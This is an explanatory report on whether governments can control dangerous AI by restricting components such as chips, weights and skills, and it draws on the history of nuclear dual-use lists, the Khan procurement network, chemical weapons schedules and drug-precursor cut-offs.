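# Controlling the components of dangerous AI instead of finished systems: the experience of export control lists

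## What it means to control a component, and how a control list works

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, meaning items with both ordinary and military or harmful uses, such as a valve, a solvent or a computer chip. Governments have run such controls for decades, and since 2022 the United States has applied them to hardware used for artificial intelligence.

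A government that fears a dangerous AI system can restrict the system itself, for instance by requiring a licence before anyone abroad may use a particular model. This is a finished-system control. A component control instead restricts what people need to build and run such a system: the chips that train it, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model (its weights), or the skills a model must have before it can do harm.

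The United States has tried controlling both components and finished systems. From October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to the AI developer Anthropic and required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The chip rule covers a product with many harmless buyers, but the letter led to every customer being cut off even though it covered only one company's products.

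### From list entry to licence

A control list is an official list of items, described by technical features, that need a licence to leave a country. The American list for dual-use goods is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

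Entry 2A226, which BIS uses as an example in its definitions, has the usual form. It covers only valves that have a nominal size of 5 millimetres or more, a bellows seal, and a construction wholly of, or lined with, aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel, or a nickel alloy with more than 60 per cent nickel by weight. The size and the nickel content are thresholds, measurable values above which an item falls under a control. An otherwise identical 4-millimetre valve needs no licence under this entry, and neither does one made of an alloy that is half nickel. Because the thresholds are numbers, a sales clerk can reach the same answer as an engineer without knowing what the buyer wants the valve for. Anyone who wants to avoid the licence can also see exactly how far to reduce the specification.

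The exporter classifies the item and stays liable for mistakes, though BIS must supply a classification to anyone who requests one. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry goes into a residual class, EAR99. Each entry on the list gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter of a listed item then checks a chart that has columns for these reasons and a row for each country. An X in the cell means that the sale needs a licence.

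Thresholds work poorly for ordinary-looking parts. A bracket for a fighter aircraft may have no property that a number could single out, so lists also cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item, and that phrase needs a legal test of its own. BIS applies the test in two steps. An item counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the entry describes, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. BIS then releases many of the parts that this wide definition has swept in:

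- screws, washers, springs, wire and similar hardware, whatever their shape;
- parts equivalent to ones already in production for an unlisted product;
- parts that the maker developed for listed and unlisted products alike, or for no particular product.

A maker who argues that a part should not be controlled because of the purpose it was developed for must have documents from the time of development to prove that purpose. Without them, the part stays under control.

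BIS illustrates the test with a garage-door opener. Like the equipment for setting off explosives that entry 1A007 covers, the opener sends a coded signal that triggers an action at a distance. The opener falls outside the entry because its range is shorter and its coding simpler than such equipment usually requires.

When a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies for one and officials decide case by case. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its *Best Practice Documents* (2018) describe how licensing works for the most sensitive goods. The application names the item, its quantity, the purchaser and the end user. Officials judge whether the quantity and technical level suit the stated purpose. They may also visit the recipient before deciding, if the recipient's country consents, and may verify the shipment afterwards.

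For less sensitive goods, a government can replace individual review with a licence exception, a standing permission to export a listed item without applying if the exporter meets stated conditions. BIS's *License exceptions* includes one for advanced computing items that requires the exporter to notify BIS beforehand. Under the Wassenaar guidance, exporters who rely on exceptions should keep records of what they sent, when and to whom. Exceptions determine how many nominally controlled transfers anybody reviews.

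The American rules exempt almost all published knowledge. BIS does not regulate unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public, for example on an open website, without restrictions on further distribution. The results of fundamental research are also exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no limits on doing so. The exemption depends on whether the information is public, not on how dangerous it is, so a listed production method that needs a licence while it is still private to a company no longer needs one after it appears in a journal. BIS still controls a few kinds of published material, including some encryption software and files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm.

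American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a piece of equipment can count as a release, so a firm may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign engineer on its own staff.

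An end-use control, or catch-all control, requires a licence because of who will use an item or for what, even if the item is on no list. BIS applies such controls to unlisted items bound for certain nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, European Union law covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and also military use in countries under an arms embargo. In 2003 the Wassenaar states agreed that, for embargoed destinations, the licence requirement should arise when the authorities tell the exporter that the goods may have a military use, or when the exporter already knows this and must report it.

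American chip policy has recently focused more on who uses the chips. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop foreign firms from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The rule requires a licence for advanced computing items that serve a data centre providing significant computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

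Such controls don't restrict ordinary buyers, but they work only if the seller can find out who the buyer really is. Corporate ownership makes that hard. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended this change that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

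### The four regimes behind the lists

Most entries on national lists originate in one of four groups of states, which *The export control regimes*, by Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues, surveys. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in 1974, covers nuclear and nuclear-related materials, software and technology. The Australia Group (1985) covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers unmanned vehicles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1995) covers conventional arms and a broad range of other dual-use goods. At the end of 2017 each had between 35 and 48 members. All four decide by consensus, so one member can block a change, and their agreements are politically but not legally binding. Exporters have to obey an entry once a state, or the European Union for its members, has put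 it into law. Wassenaar members last amended their lists in December 2025, but an amendment may take effect on different dates in different states.

### Arguments for and against controlling parts

Component controls are attractive mainly because they act early. An AI developer needs chips before it can train a model, so denying it chips may prevent a dangerous system from being built. Parts are also easier to observe than intentions, and some come from so few makers that a handful of governments can control the whole supply.

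*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls for a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI training. It proposes limiting computing power because regulators can count it and because chips pass through chokepoints in manufacture and distribution. It recommends this over testing models for dangerous abilities, since such tests cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

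However, most people who buy a dual-use item mean no harm, and they all face the paperwork and delay. A buyer who cannot get a controlled part may substitute an uncontrolled one that does the same job. Lists also become outdated, because a performance limit that singles out the most advanced equipment in one year covers ordinary goods some years later, and then burdens trade that nobody meant to restrict. In AI, a fixed limit can also become too loose, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing.

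According to Evans's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), international cooperation on export controls rests on three assumptions: that states can know whom to target, can control the transfer of the technology, and can define the items to be controlled. The Wassenaar states' criteria for listing a dual-use item address the last two. Members consider whether the item is available outside the group, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it.

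Software is hard to control effectively. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, industry objected, and by 2000 the government had largely removed the restrictions, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, warned that governments might by default apply to AI the kind of controls they had applied to cryptography. Like cryptography, the report noted, AI runs on general-purpose hardware, consists of algorithms and not objects, has a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The report advised avoiding such controls or at least adopting them very cautiously. It cited the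 difficulties of regulating network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 2013 had added intrusion software, roughly software that defeats a device's protections, to its lists. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that limits on the spread of AI code could fully succeed, since compliance would be imperfect and a well-funded adversary could steal the code.

This warning applies more to AI software than to AI hardware. Developers train the largest models on specialised chips, a trend Brundage and colleagues also noted, and chips are much harder to copy than software.

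### The arithmetic of one stopped transfer

A simple formula helps to compare the two kinds of control. Suppose that officials review every controlled transfer. Let N be the number of controlled transfers in a year, h the number of those that would contribute to harm, d the share of the harmful ones that officials detect, and s the share that escapes by substitution. Then:

Licences reviewed per harmful transfer stopped = N / (h × d × (1 − s))

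All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Invented case | N | h | d | s | Reviews per harmful transfer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common component | 10,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Finished system | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Component, with an exception for 9,000 low-risk sales | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Component on an ageing list | 20,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 10,000 |

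Controlling the component takes 400 times as many reviews per harmful transfer stopped as controlling the finished system. Substitution accounts for a factor of only 2, and the volume of ordinary trade accounts for the other factor of 200. A well-drawn licence exception therefore helps more than anything officials could do about substitutes. But if two of the ten harmful buyers qualify for the exception, the control stops 3.2 harmful transfers a year instead of 4. The last row shows what happens when ordinary goods improve enough to fall under an entry while substitutes also improve.

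The detection rate of 0.8 is probably too high for parts that can change hands after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on the ability to verify how buyers use the chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities. If d were 0.2, the component in the first row would require 10,000 reviews per stop.

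The formula's most important omission is timing. It gives a refused part the same value as a refused finished system, although the part may be refused years earlier. A finished-system control can act only once the system exists, and by then its maker has it and a thief may have it too. In the invented finished-system case, officials stop eight out of ten harmful transfers. If the system is a file, either of the two recipients who got through can copy it for everyone else, so the low cost per stop matters little. The formula also ignores the time a buyer needs to find a substitute. It counts the control as a complete failure if the buyer took three years to find one, when the government may have hoped only for a three-year delay.

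Officials also get several chances to stop a project that needs several listed parts. If each purchase fails with probability 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5, from the first row) and a project needs five different parts, the chance that at least one purchase fails is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. This assumes that the five attempts are independent, which they seldom would be, since a buyer who has found one dishonest middleman can use them again. The formula also leaves out buyers whom the rule deters from trying, and honest people who lose a sale or a research project because of delays.

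### Three kinds of AI component

Some AI components suit a control list better than others. The physical ones, chips and the machines that make them, are most like the valve, because officials can measure them against performance thresholds, count them and seize them.

A control list can specify model weights by properties such as the amount of computing used to train them, but the weights are hard to control because they can be copied at almost no cost and sent across a border in minutes. If the developer posts the file openly, the American exemption for published software removes it from control.

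Skills, such as finding flaws in software or planning a long task and carrying it out with tools, are the hardest components to list. They don't exist apart from the model, and the same skill that lets an attacker break into a program lets its owner repair it. Some AI companies' safety policies still use them as "precursor capabilities", meaning skills that a dangerous capability requires and that tend to appear before it. A list entry for a skill would need to specify a test score, as the entry for valves specifies a diameter.

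## Centrifuge parts and the nuclear dual-use list

The valve entry on the American list has the same figures as an entry on the dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG adopted that list in 1992, after its older list had failed to stop Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium, which ran until the Gulf War of 1991. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The NSG's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains, without naming Iraq, that a large part of the effort went into buying industrial goods that the NSG's rules did not cover and using them to build the nuclear equipment that the rules did cover.

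### The gap before 1992

The states that export nuclear technology had known about this weakness for fifteen years. They first met in 1975, after India had set off a nuclear explosion with the help of Canadian and American technology, and in 1978 they published a list of nuclear equipment. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British government archives, they had discussed "grey area" goods, those with both nuclear and ordinary uses, but had agreed nothing. They stopped holding full meetings after September 1977, mainly because France would not make supply conditional on the buyer opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and did not meet again until March 1991.

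In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, gave his country centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company Urenco. He went home in 1975 to run Pakistan's enrichment programme, which used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes of uranium. Pakistan mostly sought dual-use goods, which the 1970s export rules did not cover, and it had working centrifuges by 1978.

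In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be buying inverters, also called frequency changers, which supply electric motors with current at a chosen frequency. Inverters drive lifts and many other machines, but only those with an unusually high operating frequency suit a centrifuge. A British official said that treating every export as sensitive would seriously damage British trade, but that accepting every reasonable explanation would let some goods reach a weapons programme. In October 1978 another official, at the Department of Trade, doubted that a control would work but accepted it as the only practicable way to stop a particular sale.

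Britain then asked other governments to follow. It approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters and six more that it thought might. It did not approach a third group, including China, India, South Africa and Pakistan, although it thought they could make inverters if they wished. Because the suppliers no longer met, Britain had to persuade governments one at a time, and controls on dual-use goods remained uneven through the 1980s.

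The discovery of Iraq's programme gave the suppliers a reason to finish the work. A working group met four times in nine months, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced guidelines and a list of some 65 dual-use items in Warsaw in April 1992. A British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had agreed to the controls and intended to apply them by the end of that year (Hansard, 1992).

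### How the two lists divide the work

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) contains the NSG's own account of its two lists. The older trigger list covers equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing nuclear material. Exporting such an item triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the receiving country and formal assurances from its government. The newer dual-use list covers industrial items that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme, and describes them mostly by performance.

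The trigger list is illustrative, so it includes examples and notes to help governments judge whether a new product belongs on it. The dual-use list is definitive, and an item that does not meet the terms of an entry is not covered, however useful it might be to a weapons builder. The NSG admits only items that are both "significant" and "controllable".

Frequency changers appear on both lists. Those especially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges are on the trigger list. Industrial ones are on the dual-use list if they meet certain performance thresholds, and nobody has to establish what their makers intended.

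The conditions of sale for dual-use items are lighter, because the buyers are mostly factories. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the exporting government should obtain a statement from the end user of what the item is for and where it will be used, and an assurance that it will not be used for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the exporting government should also require its own consent for any resale abroad. Officials should consider whether the item suits the stated use and whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchases.

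### Three entries and their ordinary buyers

The July 2023 text of the guidelines gives these thresholds for three items that centrifuge builders have wanted.

| Item | When the entry applies | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| Maraging steel, an exceptionally strong steel | It can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C. Pieces with no dimension above 75 mm are exempt. | Aircraft parts, dies and moulds |
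| Frequency changers | Multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more, a frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent, all three together | High-speed machine tools and other motor-driven equipment |
| Carbon fibre | A specific modulus of 12.7 million metres or more, or a specific tensile strength of 235,000 metres or more | Aircraft, wind turbines, sports equipment |

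The European Union revised its own list in November 2025, partly to include the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) changes up to July 2024. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the revision changed none of these three entries. The NSG updated its dual-use list again in July 2025.

The entries differ greatly in how many harmless buyers they affect. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 hertz, so a threshold of 600 hertz excludes the drives in lifts and most pumps. The carbon fibre threshold excludes far fewer harmless buyers. It is based on specific modulus, which is a material's stiffness divided by its weight per unit volume. A common commercial fibre has a stiffness of about 230 gigapascals and a density of about 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre, so its specific modulus is 230 × 10⁹ / (1,800 × 9.8), or about 13.0 million metres, just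 over the limit. A supplier may therefore need a licence to ship such fibre to a foreign bicycle maker, as it would for a centrifuge builder.

The NSG says that its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. If so, the harm to ordinary buyers is mainly paperwork, delay and sales that nobody pursues, none of which appear in a count of refusals. States outside the group have complained more broadly that it seeks to deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology and imposes rules that they had no part in making.

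The NSG also has to keep the figures current. It began a full review of both lists in 2010 and finished in 2013 with 54 amendments. A standing group of technical experts now advises on changes. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, notes that these experts also discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control.

### Under the threshold and around the list

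Several provisions in the guidelines address the risk that a buyer will order something slightly below a numerical threshold and improve it afterwards. The steel entry covers metal "capable of" the stated strength, before or after heat treatment, so a seller cannot avoid a licence by shipping the steel unhardened. The list also covers software specially designed to raise a frequency changer's performance to the controlled level. Without that provision, a buyer could import a frequency changer that its maker had limited by software and remove the limit later. Under a general note, governments should not let a controlled component leave inside an uncontrolled machine if it is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

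The NSG has not solved the problem of parts. In another note, it asks each government to do what it can to stop buyers from getting around the controls by importing component parts, and to keep looking for "a workable definition" of such parts. For goods that really do fall below the listed thresholds, end-use control is the remaining safeguard.

The best-documented evasion was by Khan's network, and it did not depend on thresholds. The network began by buying for Pakistan and later turned to selling. According to openDemocracy, its first major deal was in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. Iran then struggled to buy the parts itself. In 1993 it resumed contact and agreed to buy machines and parts, and the relationship continued on and off until about 1999. The network also made deals with North Korea and Libya.

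Libya's order was the largest. *AQ Khan Redux*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes it as a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan would have had to buy or machine about a million parts. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that investigators who inspected Libya's equipment identified about half a dozen key workshops. The network chose each workshop according to the component it needed and the materials and equipment required to make it. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described components designed in one country, manufactured in a second, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth, for use in a fifth.

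The best-known workshop was at Scope, a Malaysian company in the Scomi group, which supplied tools to the oil industry. A South African workshop built a system to run an array of 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates, where the network had its Dubai hub, belonged to the NSG.

The middlemen also concealed who the end user was. The Washington Times (2004) quotes a Malaysian police statement that a Dubai-based businessman acted as go-between for the components bound for Libya. Scomi's officials said they had not known the parts were for a nuclear device or for Libya. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a digest of a press investigation, reports that somebody in Dubai relabelled one consignment "used machinery". An end-user statement gives little protection against this kind of trade,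 because the manufacturer can truthfully name a trading company in Dubai as its customer without knowing where the goods go next.

### The BBC China and the rules that followed

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services learned that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) put the value of the cargo at tens of millions of dollars. The German government and the shipping company agreed to divert the ship to a port in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers in October. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that a US Navy ship escorted the freighter and that investigators found several thousand components. American officials credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which sixteen countries cooperated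 against weapons programmes, for the interception.

The shipment's several thousand parts were less than one per cent of the million that Libya's plant needed, and RUSI counts it as the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. The search missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans themselves reported it. The Mail & Guardian, citing an IAEA report, traced its contents to Malaysia, while an expert quoted by Reuters in Business Recorder said a workshop in Turkey had assembled them.

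The seizure exposed the buyer and the sellers. In December 2003 Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and American officials called the interception one factor in that decision. The seizure also led to the police raid on the South African workshop. Intelligence services, rather than a licensing office, had caught the cargo, and they told the Malaysian authorities about the factory only in November.

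In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 required all states to set up effective export controls, including controls on end users. This extended the duty to countries outside the NSG, which closed part of the gap that the network had used, at least on paper. The NSG adopted a catch-all rule the same year, so members should now require a licence for unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear explosive.

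A catch-all rule needs information to work, and the NSG's arrangements supply some. Since 1992, a member that refuses a dual-use sale has notified the others, which should not approve the same sale without consulting it first. The guidelines also encourage members to share refusals made under the catch-all rule. Manufacturers are another source. In the 1970s, Britain asked other makers of inverters to stop selling to Pakistan and used its own law to prevent transfers there. It also asked makers whether they controlled inverters sold for enrichment.

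### Delay or prevention

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and a former State Department adviser, has made the strongest case that the controls no longer work. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, draws on the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. He says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. He concludes that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, and that existing policies would not have stopped past programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". States' industrial abilities had grown while the technology had not advanced.

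According to Carnegie (2010), countries rarely build nuclear weapons programmes without help from other states, firms or illicit networks. The source is a summary of a discussion with Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who have both written books on nuclear supply.

Both accounts can be right, since Kemp asks what countries could do unaided and Kroenig and Albright describe what most of them did. If a country could develop a centrifuge itself but prefers to buy one because that is quicker, blocking the purchase delays the country without stopping it. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because the histories of the five best-known buyers differ in too many ways.

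- **Pakistan** went from Khan's return in 1975 to working centrifuges in about three years. It had stolen designs, an experienced director and almost no controls on the goods it wanted.
- **Iran** had designs from 1987 and was still short of parts in 1993. The NSG's dual-use list existed for only the last year or so of that period, so the list cannot explain most of the delay. Some national controls applied earlier, and Iran was at war until 1988.
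- **Iraq** bought dual-use goods largely before any common list covered them. War and United Nations inspectors ended its programme in 1991, so nobody knows how long it would have needed.
- **Libya** ran its secret project for about twenty years without producing a weapon.
- **North Korea** also dealt with Khan, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor, and controls on centrifuge parts do not affect that route.

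A control list alone did not end any of the five programmes. Stewart thinks that if the NSG had kept meeting after 1977, it would probably have coordinated controls on the goods that Pakistan and Iraq were buying. Those controls would have created more obstacles for both countries, but would not necessarily have made either fail. In a separate study of the 1990s, Stewart argues that the reforms after Iraq were too narrow. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) found that exports by Russia, China and North Korea were largely unaffected by traditional nonproliferation tools, though in some cases these tools may slow a weapons programme, raise its cost or attach a stigma to it.

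Libya is the hardest case to interpret. Kemp attributes its failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions that could not run a research programme, but he accepts that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Libya tried to get around its weaknesses by buying a complete plant, which the Los Angeles Times reported could have produced enough uranium for several bombs a year. This required many shipments and many workshops, any of which could expose the buyer. Export controls and interceptions may therefore hinder the least capable governments most, because they have the greatest need to buy.

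Kemp's evidence also comes only from countries that started centrifuge programmes, so it cannot show how many governments decided against starting one because of the cost and the risk of exposure. He notes that most countries with centrifuges did not go on to build weapons, and he attributes this to security ties, trade and international norms. If he is right, the spread of centrifuges is a poor measure of the spread of nuclear weapons, and diplomacy deserves some of the credit given to export controls.

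The controls that worked did so partly because the goods were physical, so a government that learned of a shipment could stop the ship. It also helped that few countries made the critical items at first, which is why Britain could begin with five governments in 1978. That advantage faded as industry spread. Malaysia and Turkey, where Khan's network later had parts made or assembled, were on none of Britain's lists of possible inverter makers.

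The third condition was that a centrifuge is hard to build even with the drawings and money for parts, as Iran found after 1987. The NSG's definition of controlled technology now includes training and working knowledge as well as blueprints. However, Khan had given Pakistan centrifuge designs in 1974, four years before the suppliers published their first list.

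## Chemical precursors and the measured effect of cutting them off

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. Nerve agents and synthetic drugs both depend on precursors, many of which have lawful buyers, so governments face the same difficulty as with centrifuge parts. For drugs, however, economists have used prices and hospital admissions to work out how much one cut-off achieved and how long the effect lasted.

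### The Australia Group's list

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. According to the Australia Group's history, Iraq had obtained at least some of the precursors through legitimate trade. Several countries then introduced export controls on such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get round them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, seven years before the nuclear suppliers agreed their dual-use list. The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it expects members to refuse to export a listed item when they suspect a weapons programme.

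The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) identifies each precursor by its name and registry number. A seller can check a registry number faster than the properties of a valve. But a valve entry covers every valve above a certain size, while a registry number covers only one molecule. A slightly altered molecule has a different number, so the control is easy to avoid.

### The Convention's schedules and the general purpose criterion

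The list also gives each precursor's status under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Twelve of the first fourteen entries appear in the treaty's lists, called schedules.

The treaty's three schedules sort chemicals by danger and by the scale of their civilian use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, gives the criteria in its *Annex on Chemicals*. Schedule 1 covers weapons, their close chemical relatives and certain precursors, all with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk but that armies have used as weapons or that are important for making them. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, one Schedule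 2 precursor of a nerve agent is also a flame retardant, and a precursor of mustard gas is a common solvent in inks. Phosgene, a weapon of the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it to make plastics.

The schedules identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check, but according to the annex they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". That definition is in Article II of the treaty, and lawyers call it the general purpose criterion. Under it, every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A tank of phosgene that is lawful at a plastics factory may therefore be a weapon at a site with no use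 for phosgene.

The criterion works like an end-use control that covers all chemicals, including ones nobody has yet made. Its weakness is that intention is hard to inspect, so the treaty relies partly on numerical limits. A plant that carries out the final stage of making an unlisted chemical can count as a weapons factory if the chemical is usable as a weapon and the country uses no more than one tonne of it a year for permitted purposes. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count if the by-product is no more than 3 per cent of its output and the plant is open to inspection.

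A poisoning in 2018 showed why the treaty needs both the criterion and the schedules. In March of that year, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and on his daughter. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents decades earlier, but no schedule listed them. The attack still violated the treaty because the criterion covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. However, the routine declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to Novichok agents. In November 2019 the member states added them and some other nerve agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. This was the first change to the schedules since 1997. Most of the new entries cover families of related chemicals.

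States have a reason to be slow in listing a chemical, because the entry has to identify it, and would-be poisoners can then learn that the chemical works.

### The methamphetamine cut-off of 1995

Chemical weapons programmes are few and secret, so it is hard to measure what precursor controls have prevented. The best measurement of the effect of cutting off a component comes from the illegal drug trade.

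In mid-1995 the American government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before the action and in the months after it. Because the government chose the date, a sudden change straight afterwards probably came from the loss of supply rather than a change in demand.

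| Measure | Change after the cut-off | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35 per cent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
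| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50 per cent | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

These are large effects, but they did not all fade at the same speed. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, while measures of users' health and the drug's purity took longer. If hospital admissions climbed back at a steady rate over the 18 months, the average reduction was 25 per cent, so the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That estimate rests on a single event, and something other than new precursor supplies may explain part of the recovery.

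The producers had already shown that they could adapt. In April 1994 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) began requiring records and reports on sales of ephedrine tablets, a medicine used as a precursor. The DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* describes a "dramatic change" soon afterwards in the precursors that illegal laboratories chose. The laboratories switched to medicines that the new rule did not cover.

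Later controls moved production as well as changing its ingredients. When American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor, the number of laboratories in those states fell by 36 per cent, but methamphetamine use did not measurably change, which suggests that imports replaced the lost production. In the Czech Republic, small producers had supplied most of the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a statistical study of the Czech case, found that precursor rules did not necessarily reduce the market or the number of poisonings, while organised crime groups and foreign nationals became more involved. Such rules may therefore shift the trade from small producers to larger ones that can evade them.

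### Seven listed fentanyl precursors and their substitutes

The same adaptation has occurred with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, over a longer period and against a worldwide list. Under a United Nations convention of 1988, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of member states, votes on which precursors to control. The International Narcotics Control Board, an expert body, proposes many of the listings. According to its *Precursors* (2025), two fentanyl precursors came under international control in October 2017, three more in November 2022, and another two on 3 December 2024.

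Each round of listings added chemicals that traffickers had turned to after the previous round. The procedure also gave traffickers time, because a listing takes effect only 180 days after the Secretary-General notifies governments. The commission voted to list the last two chemicals in March 2024, and the listing took effect eight and a half months later. In 2023, the United States had already seized 2.5 tons of one of them on its way to Mexico, enough to make 1.2 to 2.8 tons of fentanyl. That year it also seized 650 kilograms of another chemical that is still not on the international list.

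Some of the substitutes are ordinary industrial chemicals, while others exist only because of the list. The International Narcotics Control Board uses the term "designer precursor" for a close relative of a controlled chemical made to avoid the controls. A "masked" precursor is a disguised form of a controlled chemical that a buyer can easily convert back. The board's records for 2023 include the first seizure of one masked fentanyl precursor, six kilograms in the United States. Across all drugs, governments reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances to the board's information system in the year to November 2024. Only 18 of those substances, or 12 per cent, were under international control.

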